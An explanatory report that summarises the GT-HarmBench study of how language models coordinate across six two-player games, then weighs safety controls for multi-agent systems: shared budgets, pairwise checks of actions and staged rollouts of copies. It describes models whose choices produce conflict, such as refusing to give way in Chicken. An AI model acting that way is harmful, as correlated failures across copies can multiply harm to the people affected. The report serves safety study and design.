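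Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested miscoordination and conflict in *GT-HarmBench*. They started with 1,612 entries in a database of AI risks and used GPT-5.1 to select those involving strategic choices by several parties. GPT-5.1 then turned these into two-player stories, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, and filtered out any that were unrealistic or didn't fit the intended game. This left 1,535 scenarios based on six games.

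In each main test, the same model played both sides, with no communication between them. The score is the share of cases in which their combined choices led to the highest total payoff. The table covers 15 models.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | each gains by defecting, but both lose if both do | 47% | 2% to 98% |
| **Chicken** | each wants the other to give way, but disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 36% to 92% |
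| **Battle of the Sexes** | both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 23% to 68% |
| **Stag Hunt** | the best option is risky unless both take it | 57% | 20% to 85% |
| **Coordination** | both need to match | 80% | 50% to 92% |
| **No Conflict** | nothing, as a check on the test | 100% | 96% to 100% |

Across all scenarios, the models averaged 61%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at 87%, and Qwen3 30B lowest, at 33%. More capable models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 63%, while the older GPT-4o scored 76%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

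Small changes in presentation affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. In the coordination game, shuffling the options lowered scores by 10.5 points because some models had relied on choosing the first option.

Testing a model repeatedly gives some idea of how copies of it would behave. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on each of 278 scenarios, and on average a model made its most common choice in 92% of runs. If a model usually chooses badly in some scenario, most copies facing it would make the same bad choice, so their failures would be much closer to correlated than to independent.

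Cobben and colleagues also changed the prompts for six models to describe arrangements such as binding contracts, penalties and side payments. All five arrangements raised the average score from its baseline of 62%. Contracts added 3 points, while a trusted mediator, who privately recommends an action to each player, added 31. But in Chicken, the share of games that ended in disaster rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models often refused to give way when told that the other side would.

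The mediator succeeded partly because it existed only as text in the prompt. A real mediator would need to know the right joint action and have the trust of both sides. GPT-5.1 wrote and filtered the scenarios and was also one of the models tested. Two people independently classified a sample of 30 scenarios and agreed on the game in 26, which is reassuring, but the sample was only 2% of the set.

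### What safety costs in speed

A shared budget replaces the agents' separate limits with one total. Before an agent acts, it reserves what it needs from a central counter, which rejects any request that would exceed the total. Suppose all ten agents on the circuit have a job that needs 20 units of power for 10 minutes.

| Arrangement | Highest power use | Minutes to finish |
|---|---|---|
| **No joint limit** | 200 | 10 |
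| **Shared budget of 100** | 100 | 20 |
| **One agent at a time** | 20 | 100 |

None of these jobs could start under fixed shares of 10 units each. The shared budget doubles the time here because all the agents need power at once. If they needed it only occasionally and independently, as in the earlier example, they would rarely wait. Shared budgets therefore cause the least delay when agents behave differently, and the most when they are copies responding to the same event.

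If the counter takes 10 milliseconds per request, ten agents would wait at most a tenth of a second, which is negligible next to the time a language model spends reasoning. But the counter limits only the quantity it counts. Once the budget is used up, waiting helps only if agents free up what they were using, as they do when they stop drawing electrical power. If the budget is for money or emails, someone has to decide which jobs to drop.

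Joint checks can catch a wider range of problems, but they take much longer as the number of decisions grows. Ten proposed actions form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. At a tenth of a second per pair, checking them one after another takes 4.5 seconds for ten actions and almost 14 hours for 1,000. Checking pairs would also miss dangers that arise only when three or more actions combine. It makes sense to reserve joint checks for actions that are hard to reverse, and to compare only those that affect the same people, data or equipment.

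Staggering actions helps most when failures are correlated. An operator with 1,000 copies could start one, then 10, then 100, and then the remaining 889, taking an hour to look for problems after each of the first three groups. If all the copies share a flaw that this task triggers, the first one fails and the operator stops the rest, so there is one failure instead of 1,000. Random delays would also spread the actions out, but many copies might still act before anyone noticed a problem.

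Staggering helps much less when failures are independent. With a 0.1% failure rate, there is a 10.5% chance that any of the first 111 copies fails, so the operator will probably see no failures before releasing the other 889. Staggering also doesn't work if the harm takes longer than an hour to appear, or if the first copies receive easier inputs than the later ones. A three-hour delay is modest when a company introduces a new model version, but far too long for agents that must respond within seconds. For those agents, the operator would have to set a shared budget in advance.
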